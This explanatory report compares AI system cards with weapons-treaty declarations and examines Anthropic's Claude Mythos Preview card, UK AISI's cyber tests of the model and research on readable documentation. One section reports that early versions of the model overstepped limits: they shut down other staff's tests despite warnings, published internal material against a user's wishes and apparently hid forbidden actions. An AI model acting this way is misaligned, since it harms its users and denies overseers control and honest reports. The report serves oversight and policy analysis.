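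The visits strengthened suspicions, but an admission came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, ordered an end to the offensive programme and publicly acknowledged that it had violated the convention. An *Izvestiya* headline about his ban, listed in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*, read "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived". Russia also acknowledged an offensive programme that year on the new form for past activities, but American and British officials considered its account incomplete.

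Zilinskas writes that senior officials contradicted this admission after Vladimir Putin became president, again describing the Soviet programme as purely defensive. The Soviet documents on the programme remain classified. Most of what outsiders know comes from former Biopreparat staff, and even its managers lacked clearance to know about the highest-level decisions. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that the Russian government now asserts that it has no biological weapons stockpile and does no illegal work.

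The Soviet Union and then Russia filed a report every year from 1987 to 2021, as did only eight other states. In August 2025 a Russian delegate cited this record and added that Russia volunteers more information than the forms require. But regular filing doesn't show that the reports are accurate, since the Soviet Union filed every year from 1987 to 1991 while running a secret biological weapons program.

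Unverified reports, such as lists of laboratories, also do little to clear a state of a false accusation. The United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons for use in Southeast Asia, where witnesses described a "yellow rain". In the UNIDIR newsletter, Meselson argued that the evidence had not held up, because all the yellow material that scientists had properly examined turned out to be bee droppings. Moscow had also spent decades falsely accusing the United States of using biological weapons, according to testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

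### A data exchange with inspectors

By contrast, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990, let inspectors check what states declared. It limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each party had to report every year how many it held and where. It also had to accept a set number of visits by foreign inspectors to its declared sites, at short notice and without a right of refusal. Inspectors could then count the tanks in a barracks and compare the total with the report. They could also ask to visit undeclared sites, though the host could refuse.

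A dispute arose almost at once over three army divisions that the Soviet Union had reassigned to coastal defence under the navy. Moscow claimed that their equipment did not count towards its limits. Other parties objected and held up ratification until Moscow agreed in June 1991 to count it. They could appeal to agreed definitions, and Moscow wanted the treaty. American officials who doubted the Soviet biological report could not send inspectors and had no benefit to withhold.

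Inspections work better for tanks than for germs because tanks are large and countable, and few have a peaceful use. A fermenter, a vessel for growing microbes, can make a vaccine one month and a weapon the next. Bas ter Haar, another contributor to the UNIDIR newsletter, called the difficulty of verifying intentions the central problem for the biological convention. Inspections also depend on states' continued consent. Russia suspended its participation in the conventional forces treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

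Negotiators tried in the 1990s to add a binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes continuing disagreement in August 2026 over verification and over a Russian proposal that states report their military laboratories abroad. Even routine business can stall. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that the annual meeting of the parties in December 2025 opened and closed on the same day after Russian procedural objections. The biological reports still have no inspections after nearly forty years, whereas Europe's military notices gained them within about fifteen. This is a reason for caution about Shoker and colleagues' hope that voluntary AI measures will grow into formal rules.

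### What unverified reports still achieved

Meselson thought that regular declarations, combined with visits and exchanges of scientists, would provide a baseline from which to question anything suspicious. The Soviet report did this to a limited extent. It made more precise questions possible, but the Soviet government did not have to answer them. Before 1987 an American official could only allege that the military laboratory in Sverdlovsk worked on anthrax. Afterwards the official could ask why the Soviet Union had declared the laboratory without listing anthrax, when the city had had a known anthrax outbreak.

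The reports also created a record that later evidence could contradict. The UN unit's archive holds more than 2,300 of them, going back to 1987. Once Yeltsin had acknowledged the programme, other governments could compare his statement with five years of Soviet reports. Such a record makes lying somewhat riskier, but exposing the false reports took defectors and a change of regime, and by then the government that had filed them no longer existed.

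The clearest benefits went to the states that filed reports, and did not depend on rivals believing them. Delegations told Shearer and colleagues that collecting the information helped them learn what their own laboratories were doing, find gaps in their laws and build contacts across government. Poorer countries also used the reports to find partners for research and assistance. By January 2022, 129 parties had named an official to handle the reports, giving other states someone to contact with concerns.

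### Where system cards differ

A government's declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention is supposed to cover relevant laboratories throughout the country, including military ones. Companies write most system cards, usually about models they have chosen to release. Even honest company cards would therefore omit the systems that most worry another military, such as a secret Pentagon model, and no American official vouches for the accuracy of an American company's card.

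In other respects, developers are easier to hold to account for their model cards than states are for their declarations. A foreign scientist can send questions to a public model and compare the answers with its card, but cannot inspect a Russian laboratory remotely. A developer that publishes a false card also risks losing customers, while a foreign ministry that files a false report faces mainly embarrassment.

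The biological reports have a common format, so a reader can see what changed in a state's laboratory form from one year to the next. Cards have no common format, and developers decide what to include, so a missing test may reflect a new format, a lack of time or an unwelcome result.

Timing is the largest practical difference. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit*, each report is due by 15 April and covers the previous calendar year, so even a report filed on time contains information that is between three and a half and fifteen and a half months old. That delay is tolerable for a laboratory building, which may stand for decades. By contrast, Anthropic published its cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in June and September 2026, respectively. On the convention's timetable, other governments would have waited until April 2027 to read about either model. A developer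 can also change a model's filters within weeks of release, so a card meant to reassure a rival would need updating whenever such a change affected its claims.

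## The Claude Mythos Preview system card and the British test of it

Anthropic published a long system card for its language model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but decided not to release the model to the public, so almost no outsiders could check the card by questioning the model. UK AISI, one of the few outside bodies with access, published its own results on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic has since replaced Mythos Preview with later models, but readers can still compare the card and the British test claim by claim because both covered the same ability at about the same time.

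### The contents of the card

Anthropic published the card on 7 April 2026. It runs to about 245 pages and has eight sections.

| Section | Pages | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 6 | Training, outside testing, the decision on release |
| Evaluations under Anthropic's scaling policy | 31 | Help with chemical and biological weapons; ability to automate AI research |
| Cyber | 7 | Monitoring for misuse, test scores, outside tests |
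| Alignment | 91 | Deception, sabotage, reckless actions |
| Model welfare | 39 | Whether the model might have experiences that matter morally |
| Capabilities | 15 | Scores in programming, mathematics, science and other fields |
| Impressions | 20 | Staff observations of the model's character, with sample outputs |
| Appendix | 27 | Refusal of harmful requests, political bias, resistance to manipulation |

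The scaling policy is Anthropic's voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic withheld the model mainly because of its cyber capability, yet the section on that capability takes up about 3% of the card and refers readers to a separate blog post for the most important findings. Anthropic describes the training data only as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

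Anthropic corrected the card a day after publishing it, fixing two typos in model names and clarifying which of two similar indexes it had used to track progress. It also removed a quotation that came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Finally, it revised its account of what Eleos AI Research, an outside group, had found about Mythos Preview's welfare, because the card did not match the group's latest report. None of these changes affected the cyber section. But readers often learn an outside evaluator's findings from the developer, and the Eleos correction shows that the developer can get them wrong by accident.

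Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. The company said it wanted to document the model and learn from it while preparing later models for wider release. Only selected partners and testers could query Mythos Preview, so everyone else, including most foreign governments, had only the system card.

### From the threat to the decision

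A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers, and write exploits for many of them, with little human guidance. Defenders could use this ability to repair software, but attackers with the same access could break into systems before the repairs were ready.

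The card gives results from three in-house tests. The first was Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 security puzzles. Anthropic ran 35 of them ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved all 35 every time. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative, since it cannot distinguish between models that all get full marks.

CyberGym is a harder test in which a model must reproduce a known flaw in real open-source software from a general description. With one try at each of 1,507 tasks, Mythos Preview scored 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

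For the third test, Anthropic used flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since fixed. It gave the model 50 groups of crashes and asked it to turn them into working exploits, with five trials for each group. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a companion blog post, reports 181 working exploits and partial control in 29 further trials. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

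Two details in the card make the Firefox result less dramatic. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 exploits were not 181 separate ways into the browser. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models. It exploited four distinct flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 exploited one. The test also left out several of the browser's normal protections, so a success was not the same as breaking into an ordinary user's computer.

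Anthropic added a page and a half of results from unnamed outside testers. They tested an early version of the model, saved before training was complete. This version completed a simulated attack on a company network that no other model had finished, but it failed on a simulation of industrial equipment and found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date test environment.

Because of its findings, Anthropic restricted the model to defensive use by organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Automated monitors checked for misuse but did not block requests, because legitimate defensive work can look much like an attack. In May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) named the model's skill at developing exploits as a primary reason for the restriction.

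A reader can see how the evidence led to the decision to withhold the model, but could not have predicted that decision from Anthropic's published rules. Anthropic states in a footnote that its scaling policy did not require it to withhold the model. The card's assessment under that policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concludes that catastrophic risks "remain low". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, found it alarming that the policy had not picked up the cyber risk, but was reassured that Anthropic had held the model back anyway. A foreign government forecasting how Anthropic would handle its next model would therefore have to rely on its own view of the company's judgement.

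### A failing that Anthropic reported

Anthropic also describes in the card a safety check that missed the most important problems. Early results suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, so for the first time the company tested a model for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely as an agent on internal systems. Teams ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead, and staff gained access on 24 February.

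A few dozen significant incidents followed. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop one test, and it shut down other staff's similar tests despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it published internal technical material against the user's wishes. In a few rare cases, it appeared to hide actions it had recognised as forbidden.

Anthropic admitted that the 24-hour check had not caught the most worrying behaviour, which it found only by monitoring real use. Its automated tests could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions. Only a small group of testers had access, which reduced the variety of situations they tried, and the short deadline had led them to look for the most blatant failures. Anthropic reported that the most severe incidents all involved earlier versions and that the final model was much improved, but that the tendencies did not seem to have disappeared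 completely.

A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure, so this admission is easier to believe than a favourable test score. But readers of the card could not tell whether Anthropic had detected every serious incident or described the worst ones fairly. They could not have found out by querying the final model, since most of the incidents involved versions that Anthropic had already replaced.

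### The British test

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the two ways UK AISI tested the model, capture-the-flag challenges and cyber range tests. Capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time by having the model find and use a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model has to carry out a long series of steps in the right order, as a real attacker would.

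The institute sorts its capture-the-flag challenges into four difficulty levels. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025. It stood out less on easier challenges. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* noted that the model completed more than 85% of tasks at the second-lowest level, about the same as other leading models.

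The main range, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from first exploring it to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview took over the network in three of the ten attempts and was the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best, completed 16.

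Those averages don't show that the new model's advantage came mostly from the runs it finished. If three runs reached all 32 steps and the overall average was 22, the other seven averaged only about 18, not far ahead of Opus 4.6. Ten attempts are too few to establish how often the model would finish. By a standard statistical calculation, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

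Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. UK AISI cautioned against concluding from this that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the part of the network made up of office computers.

The institute noted other caveats. Its staff had told the model to attack and given it network access, so the test did not cover how an attacker would first get in. The ranges had no active defenders and lacked common security software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Other conditions may have led the institute to underestimate the model, whose results were still improving at the 100-million-token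 limit.

### The version problem

In May, UK AISI published results for a newer version of the same model in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. This version took over the company network in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in three of ten. The increase from three to six successes on the company network could easily be luck, but the success on Cooling Tower is harder to attribute to luck.

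Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that Logan Graham, who led Project Glasswing at Anthropic, said the company had supplied this newer version to partners at the launch. If so, the British test published in April covered a weaker model than the one partners were already using. Anthropic's card also mixed versions. Its in-house scores came from the final version unless it noted otherwise, but the outside cyber tests used an early snapshot.

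Shoker and colleagues raised a similar problem in 2023, when cards often described a different version from the one outsiders could use. A government that relied on the April test would have underestimated Mythos Preview, thinking it could not complete the industrial range when partners already had a version that could. UK AISI concluded that a developer can change a model's capabilities considerably without announcing a new model.

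### Which claims the test supported

The table compares Anthropic's main cyber claims with the April test.

| Anthropic's claim | What the British test adds |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview is a large advance on earlier models | Supports it for long attacks; shows little difference on easier single tasks |
| It can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself | Supports it, with three complete runs in ten |
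| An early version failed on a simulated industrial network | Supports it; the newer version later succeeded |
| It scored 100% on Cybench and 83% on CyberGym | Nothing; others with access could repeat these public benchmarks |
| It wrote many working exploits for an old version of Firefox | Nothing; a repeat would need access and a similar test set-up |
| It finds zero-days in major operating systems and browsers | Nothing; outsiders could examine only the few flaws that Anthropic had disclosed |
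| It found thousands more serious flaws (from the companion post) | Nothing; only Anthropic and people it chose could check |

The test most clearly supports the system card's claims about attacks on networks. UK AISI designed its own challenges and had no product to sell, so its results are much stronger evidence than another score from Anthropic would be. However, UK AISI still depended on Anthropic for access to the model and could test only the version it received.

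UK AISI tested the model on simulated networks and prepared puzzles. The test did not cover the most alarming claim, which concerned zero-days in software that millions of people use. Success on the test makes that claim more plausible, but does not establish that the model could find flaws that experts had missed for years in real programs.

Carlini and colleagues had good reason to withhold most of that evidence. Software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the possible flaws the model had found, so publishing the rest would have helped attackers. They conceded that withholding it made some of their claims "difficult to verify". One flaw they disclosed had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Outsiders could confirm from the repaired code that the disclosed flaws were real, but not that the model had found them without human help.

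For the undisclosed flaws, Carlini and colleagues offered two partial substitutes. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. From this sample, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the model had found over a thousand flaws of the highest severity. The estimate holds only if the remaining reports are as good as the reviewed ones, and outsiders could not inspect either group.

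The other substitute was a set of cryptographic hashes that Carlini and colleagues published for some unreleased reports and exploits. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly work out the document from its hash or write a different document with the same hash. Once Anthropic releases a report, which it promised to do within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw, readers can compute the report's hash and confirm that the company had that exact document in April. Until then the hash proves nothing about the contents, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, and the file could even be empty. But the method lets a developer commit to specific evidence without revealing secrets, which an ordinary system card cannot do.

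Anthropic faced a similar difficulty outside cybersecurity. In the card, it concluded that human researchers, rather than AI, were responsible for the model's unusually large gains, and it called interviews with those researchers its most direct evidence. It said the interviews were also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were commercially sensitive, and it gave outside reviewers more of those details.

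### Warning or publicity?

Critics suspected that Anthropic was advertising. The day after the announcement, the AI critic Gary Marcus argued that the tests had switched off protections that real systems have, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos Preview did, and that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors (Marcus, *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*). In an interview, the security researcher Bruce Schneier called the alarm mostly "marketing hype" (Schneier, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*).

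In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the writer Cal Newport used the card's own figures to describe the rise from 67% to 83% on CyberGym as solid progress rather than a frightening leap. He also pointed out that outsiders could hardly judge for themselves while Anthropic kept the model private. Anthropic's later card for Opus 4.7 revised the score of the comparison model, Opus 4.6, from 67% to 74%, which reduced the gap to nine points.

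That revision appears in the most thorough public review of the dispute, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. It considered CyberGym a poor guide because leading models already scored close to the realistic maximum. Newer and harder benchmarks showed a much larger gap. One of them kept standard protections switched on, which answers part of Marcus's first objection.

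Epoch AI also found that some sceptics had been comparing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview. Those two models were close. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 took over the company network in three of ten attempts, as many as Mythos Preview in April but half as many as the newer version.

The critics had a stronger case about finding flaws than about exploiting them. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and organisations that search much harder will find more flaws even with an older tool. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

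The code of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, was a demanding test because its maintainers had already searched it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly a large advance in developing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws might lie mainly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

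This evidence suggests that Anthropic's warning was largely justified, though outsiders could not fully confirm its claim of a leap in both skills. The warning may also have been good publicity. Anthropic could have let UK AISI publish first and recruited its partners quietly, but it chose a prominent launch.

### Restricted release as a costly signal

Holding back a product that customers would pay for looks like stronger evidence of sincerity than a paragraph in a card. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as pledges or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to follow through. The full 2023 brief applied the idea to companies as well as states, and judged OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 a less successful signal of commitment to safety than Anthropic's restraint at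 the time.

Whether the restriction on Mythos Preview made Anthropic's claims more credible depends on the claim. A restriction alone is poor evidence that a model is dangerous, because a developer that exaggerates a model's powers loses fewer sales by withholding it. Suppose a dramatic announcement is worth $100 million in publicity to any developer. Withholding an exceptional model for a few months costs $400 million in lost sales, but withholding a slightly improved one costs only $50 million, because customers can use the existing model instead. A developer that cares only about profit would lose $300 million by withholding the exceptional model, but gain $50 million by withholding the slightly improved one and exaggerating its powers.

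Anthropic's decision to withhold the model is better evidence of its priorities once someone else has shown that the model is exceptional. UK AISI's results, particularly those from May, made it unlikely that Anthropic was withholding an ordinary model, and the more capable the model was, the more the company probably gave up. The decision therefore did not remove the need for outside testing.

It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up by delaying the release. In October 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the delay at about four months while defending the company against the charge that it only wanted to win the race to superintelligence. He said Anthropic had trained a model of this class by February and released one to the public only in June, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). But about six weeks of that period came before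 the April announcement, and a developer would normally spend some of that time on testing anyway.

The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* relays another, less flattering explanation for the delay. According to this theory, Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve such a large model to everyone, and could do so in June only because of new supply deals. If that is right, the company gave up fewer sales than it appeared to. An outsider would need Anthropic's records of demand and spare capacity to check this.

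Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards, for general use on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Marcus saw a familiar routine, "scare, hype, release", and recalled that OpenAI had called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in 2019, when several of Anthropic's founders worked there (Marcus, *The revenge of Claude Mythos*). But the release was consistent with Anthropic's stated plan. Carlini and colleagues had written in April that the company eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, once it had better safeguards. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, written after its author had used Fable 5, accepted that the cautious roll-out had been justified but noted that users appeared to have got around the new model's safeguards soon after its release.

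Mowshowitz believed the April claims for a different reason. He wrote that he was taking Anthropic's word because the company had demonstrated real flaws and recruited some of the world's largest technology firms, and a false claim would quickly have backfired. Fearon's argument requires this kind of penalty for exaggeration. Partners such as Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare and Mozilla could check whether the model found flaws in their software. They also benefited from early access, which may have made them reluctant to complain, but the public criticism from curl's maintainer shows that an unfavourable result could come out.

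A rival state would have had less reason to feel reassured. The restriction kept Mythos Preview away from criminals and the general public, but Anthropic still used it internally, and several large American companies used it too. A Chinese official worried about American cyberattacks would have learned from the card that such a model existed and who could not use it, but only Anthropic could enforce the limits on what those with access did with it.

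## Trials of documents written for non-specialist readers

Few officials have time to read the 245-page Mythos Preview card. It is unusually long, but the 22 model cards and system cards that Campsie, Hall and wisdom collected for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (2026) came to about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words each, which takes roughly two hours to read at 250 words a minute.

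Readers complained about much shorter cards too. One person interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) thought standard model cards looked like summaries of academic papers, and another wondered how many people would read them through at work. In 2023, Shoker and colleagues asked for readable, accessible cards. Researchers have since interviewed policy staff about such documents and compared a short format with a long one. Their results favour short documents, but they studied mostly American readers and did not test whether those readers could spot a misleading claim.

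### What outside readers look for

For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024), Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people outside technology companies in 2023 to find out what they made of cards and similar documents. Six worked in law or regulation and 13 in civil society groups. Each participant chose a type of document, such as a model card or a system card, and commented aloud while reading a real example.

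Many participants objected to the documents' content as well as their presentation, so simpler wording alone would not have satisfied them. An attorney who read a model card for face recognition complained that it separated the model from its uses, "which is where the harms happen". Others wanted to know who had decided what problem the model should solve, and what policy choices lay behind seemingly technical decisions. A researcher reading Meta's card for the Instagram feed noticed that it described only some of the rules for choosing posts, and suspected that Meta had disclosed only harmless ones.

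Participants also worried that companies publish such documents for their least controversial models and keep quiet about the ones that most need outside scrutiny. Kawakami and colleagues did the study at Microsoft, and some people refused to take part in research funded by a technology company, so the critics who did take part may have been milder than average.

Benchmark scores pose a different problem for officials. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks at work or decided against it. They were comfortable using scores to rank models, and a bad score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it approved. But one of the three policy specialists said that policy requires an understanding of "the absolute capabilities, rather than the relative capabilities". For example, an official may learn that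 a new model scores ten points higher than the last one on a chemistry test and still not know whether it could help someone make a weapon.

### A short card against a full report

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on format in *Impact Assessment Card*. They designed a one-page card that lists an AI system's purpose, data, accuracy, benefits and risks, measures to reduce those risks, and a contact for complaints. They kept most phrases to 11 words or fewer and aimed for a reading age of about 16 or 17.

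The researchers then recruited 235 people living in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts, and 105 members of the public who matched the population in age, sex and race. Each participant considered two invented supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises customers' faces and a camera that reads number plates in the car park. Participants received the card for one system and, for the other, a longer report that covered the same topics in more detail.

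After reading each document, participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, and members of the public wrote to the operator. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. Participants also rated each document's usability on a standard questionnaire.

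| Group | Email quality, report → card | Average time, report → card | Usability out of 100, report → card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 → 3.53 | 7 min 40 s → 6 min 5 s | 59 → 67 | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 → 3.59 | 9 min 55 s → 7 min 24 s | 58 → 69 | 58% |
| Members of the public | 1.91 → 2.92 | 6 min 34 s → 5 min 26 s | 49 → 63 | 70% |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. Members of the public with the card outscored compliance experts with the report, by 2.92 to 2.31. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly did not write noticeably better emails than those who rated it low.

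The scoring may have favoured the card. An email earned high marks if it made a clear recommendation and gave varied arguments about risks, benefits, data and ways to reduce the risks. The card had sections on these topics, so a participant could do well by working through them in order.

The experiment also did not check whether readers would notice a missing test or a misleading figure. Noticing these matters more when the author has a motive to mislead. One developer found the card "a little simple" and suspected it left out part of the big picture. Bogucka and colleagues put a code on the card that links to the full report, and they do not consider the card a replacement for the report where claims need detailed evidence.

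The compliance experts are the most similar of the three groups to government officials, since they worked in legal roles and used AI at least weekly. But a supermarket camera is a much easier subject than a frontier language model. A short format may also reduce readers' trust in the AI, which would be a drawback in a document meant to reassure them. Bogucka and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than longer ones but trusted the AI slightly less after reading it.

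### Plain-language summaries with warnings

For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built an online tool that gathers published test scores and shows each one with information about its source. The project is separate from the similarly named EvalCards proposal.

The researchers interviewed technical and policy staff between February and April 2026 to find out what readers needed. They list 12 participants but elsewhere give the total as ten. Three of the five policy participants ran or led AI evaluations for a government, so these three knew far more about testing than most officials do.

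Technical readers most often lacked the settings needed to repeat a test. Policy readers didn't have time to piece together technical details and wanted clear conclusions. They also wanted to know who had reported a score and whether it was documented well enough to interpret. Both groups had trouble telling whether two scores were comparable.

The tool therefore offers two views of the same data. The research view lists missing settings, such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The summary view, which opens by default, replaces the list with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also adds short notes on what each benchmark measures, its purpose and its main caveat.

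A comparability warning appears when scores for the same model on the same benchmark differ by more than 5% of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores of 84 and 91 would trigger a warning, but 84 and 88 would not. The tool compares results from different organisations, as well as results from one organisation under different settings. The research view lists the settings that differ, while the summary view gives a short caution.

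This simple rule does not account for chance. Two lucky answers on a 30-task benchmark raise the score by almost seven points, enough to trigger a warning, while a three-point gap on a 10,000-task benchmark triggers none, even though it is very unlikely to be luck. The tool can also mistake one benchmark for another with a similar name. It identified 77% correctly in a sample of 200, so some warnings may come from comparing two different tests.

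Reuel and colleagues had collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models by June 2026. For 98% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so an official usually has nothing to compare a developer's figure with. Scores differed by enough to trigger a warning in about half of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model.

Almost 97% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 pairings that both developers and outsiders reported, the outsiders' entries contained an average of 17% of the basic settings, while the developers' entries contained none. The collection is incomplete, so developers may have published some of these settings elsewhere, but an official would still have to find them.

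Interviewees who tried the tool generally liked it, and one policy specialist described the time it saved as "huge". This is weaker evidence than the supermarket experiment because Reuel and colleagues did not measure whether the tool helped anyone understand the scores better. They plan further research with users.

### Comparing one score

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Reuel and colleagues found that three organisations had reported scores on it for OpenAI's GPT-5, ranging from 84.7% (LLM Stats, a website that collects scores) to 98.9% (Artificial Analysis, a testing company). If a Chinese developer reported 92% for its own model, an American official would conclude that it was about seven points ahead of GPT-5 using the LLM Stats score, or about seven points behind using the Artificial Analysis score.

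Before drawing either conclusion, the official would need to know several things about both developers' tests.

| What to find out | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model | Developers often sell several sizes or reasoning settings under similar names |
| Which problems it attempted | An average over easy topics will be higher than one over the full set |
| Number of attempts per problem | Counting the best of several attempts raises the score |
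| Limit on the length of an answer | A model that reaches the limit before finishing gets the problem wrong |
| Access to tools | A model that can run code may avoid mistakes in arithmetic |
| Who ran the test | A developer may choose favourable settings; an outsider may choose unsuitable ones |
| Whether the problems were in the training data | A model may have memorised answers |

Any of these can make a large difference. A model with an 85% chance of solving each problem on a single attempt will solve almost 98% of them in at least one of two independent attempts. A second attempt would therefore be enough to produce a gap like the one for GPT-5, although the actual cause may be something else.

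The model's version can matter even more. Reuel and colleagues found that two organisations reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the organisations may have tested different models under the same name.

Even perfectly matched scores could be of little use. A model that scores 98.9% on MATH-500 gets only five or six problems wrong, so a better model has almost no room to score higher. Readers can also learn little from the score about what the model could do in a cyberattack or a weapons laboratory, which makes it a poor basis for judging a military threat.

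### Condensing the major developers' cards

Campsie and colleagues tried to fit the most useful parts of the developers' long cards onto something the size of a Pokémon card. Length was the most obvious obstacle, but the developers' cards also differ in purpose. Some consist mainly of capability scores, while others give more space to safety tests or the model's behaviour. The number of numerical results ranges from a handful to dozens. xAI published its first extensive card only with Grok 4.6, in August 2026.

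Even when two developers used the same benchmark, they might have run it with different subsets of tasks, supporting software or amounts of reasoning. Some older benchmarks no longer distinguish between the leading models, and switching to harder benchmarks makes it difficult to compare new models with old ones.

Campsie and colleagues also struggled with properties that no single score captures well. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model", for example, but alignment claims are much harder to compare across companies than mathematics scores. Alignment claims are even harder to judge when models recognise that they are being tested.

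Free Systems' *Model Cards* is a website with trading cards for 28 models from nine developers. The GPT-6 Astra card condenses about 28,000 words into a capability rating of 99, a few scores and a short description. A newcomer can learn in seconds that the model is very strong at advanced mathematics and at learning unfamiliar games, but leaves much of the work in business tests unfinished.

A rating of 99 does not show how OpenAI ran its tests or how certain the results are. An official could use the trading cards to choose which long card to read, but not to check a developer's claims. Only two of the 28 models come from Chinese developers, so the set is also of limited use for comparing the two countries.

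### Separate documents for separate readers

*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that one document cannot serve everyone, because readers have different decisions to make. Benchmark results may be useful to a researcher or customer, but Allison-Hope and Wallace doubt that they mean much to policymakers, who need to know how a technology affects society and the economy. They also think many readers would benefit from knowing where the main risks lie and who in the company is responsible for managing them.

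Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 describes real attempts to misuse its models, including work on electronic-warfare software in China and weapons-guidance software in Yemen. Anthropic writes these reports for governments, security teams and other AI developers. A defence official could probably act on such a case more easily than on a benchmark score, but would still depend on Anthropic to choose and describe the cases fairly.

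Allison-Hope and Wallace also want companies to use standard topics and methods, so that readers can compare companies and years. Comparison is harder if every company designs its own document for each audience. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted recommendations for company disclosures, and Allison-Hope consults for it, so both have a professional interest in better reporting.

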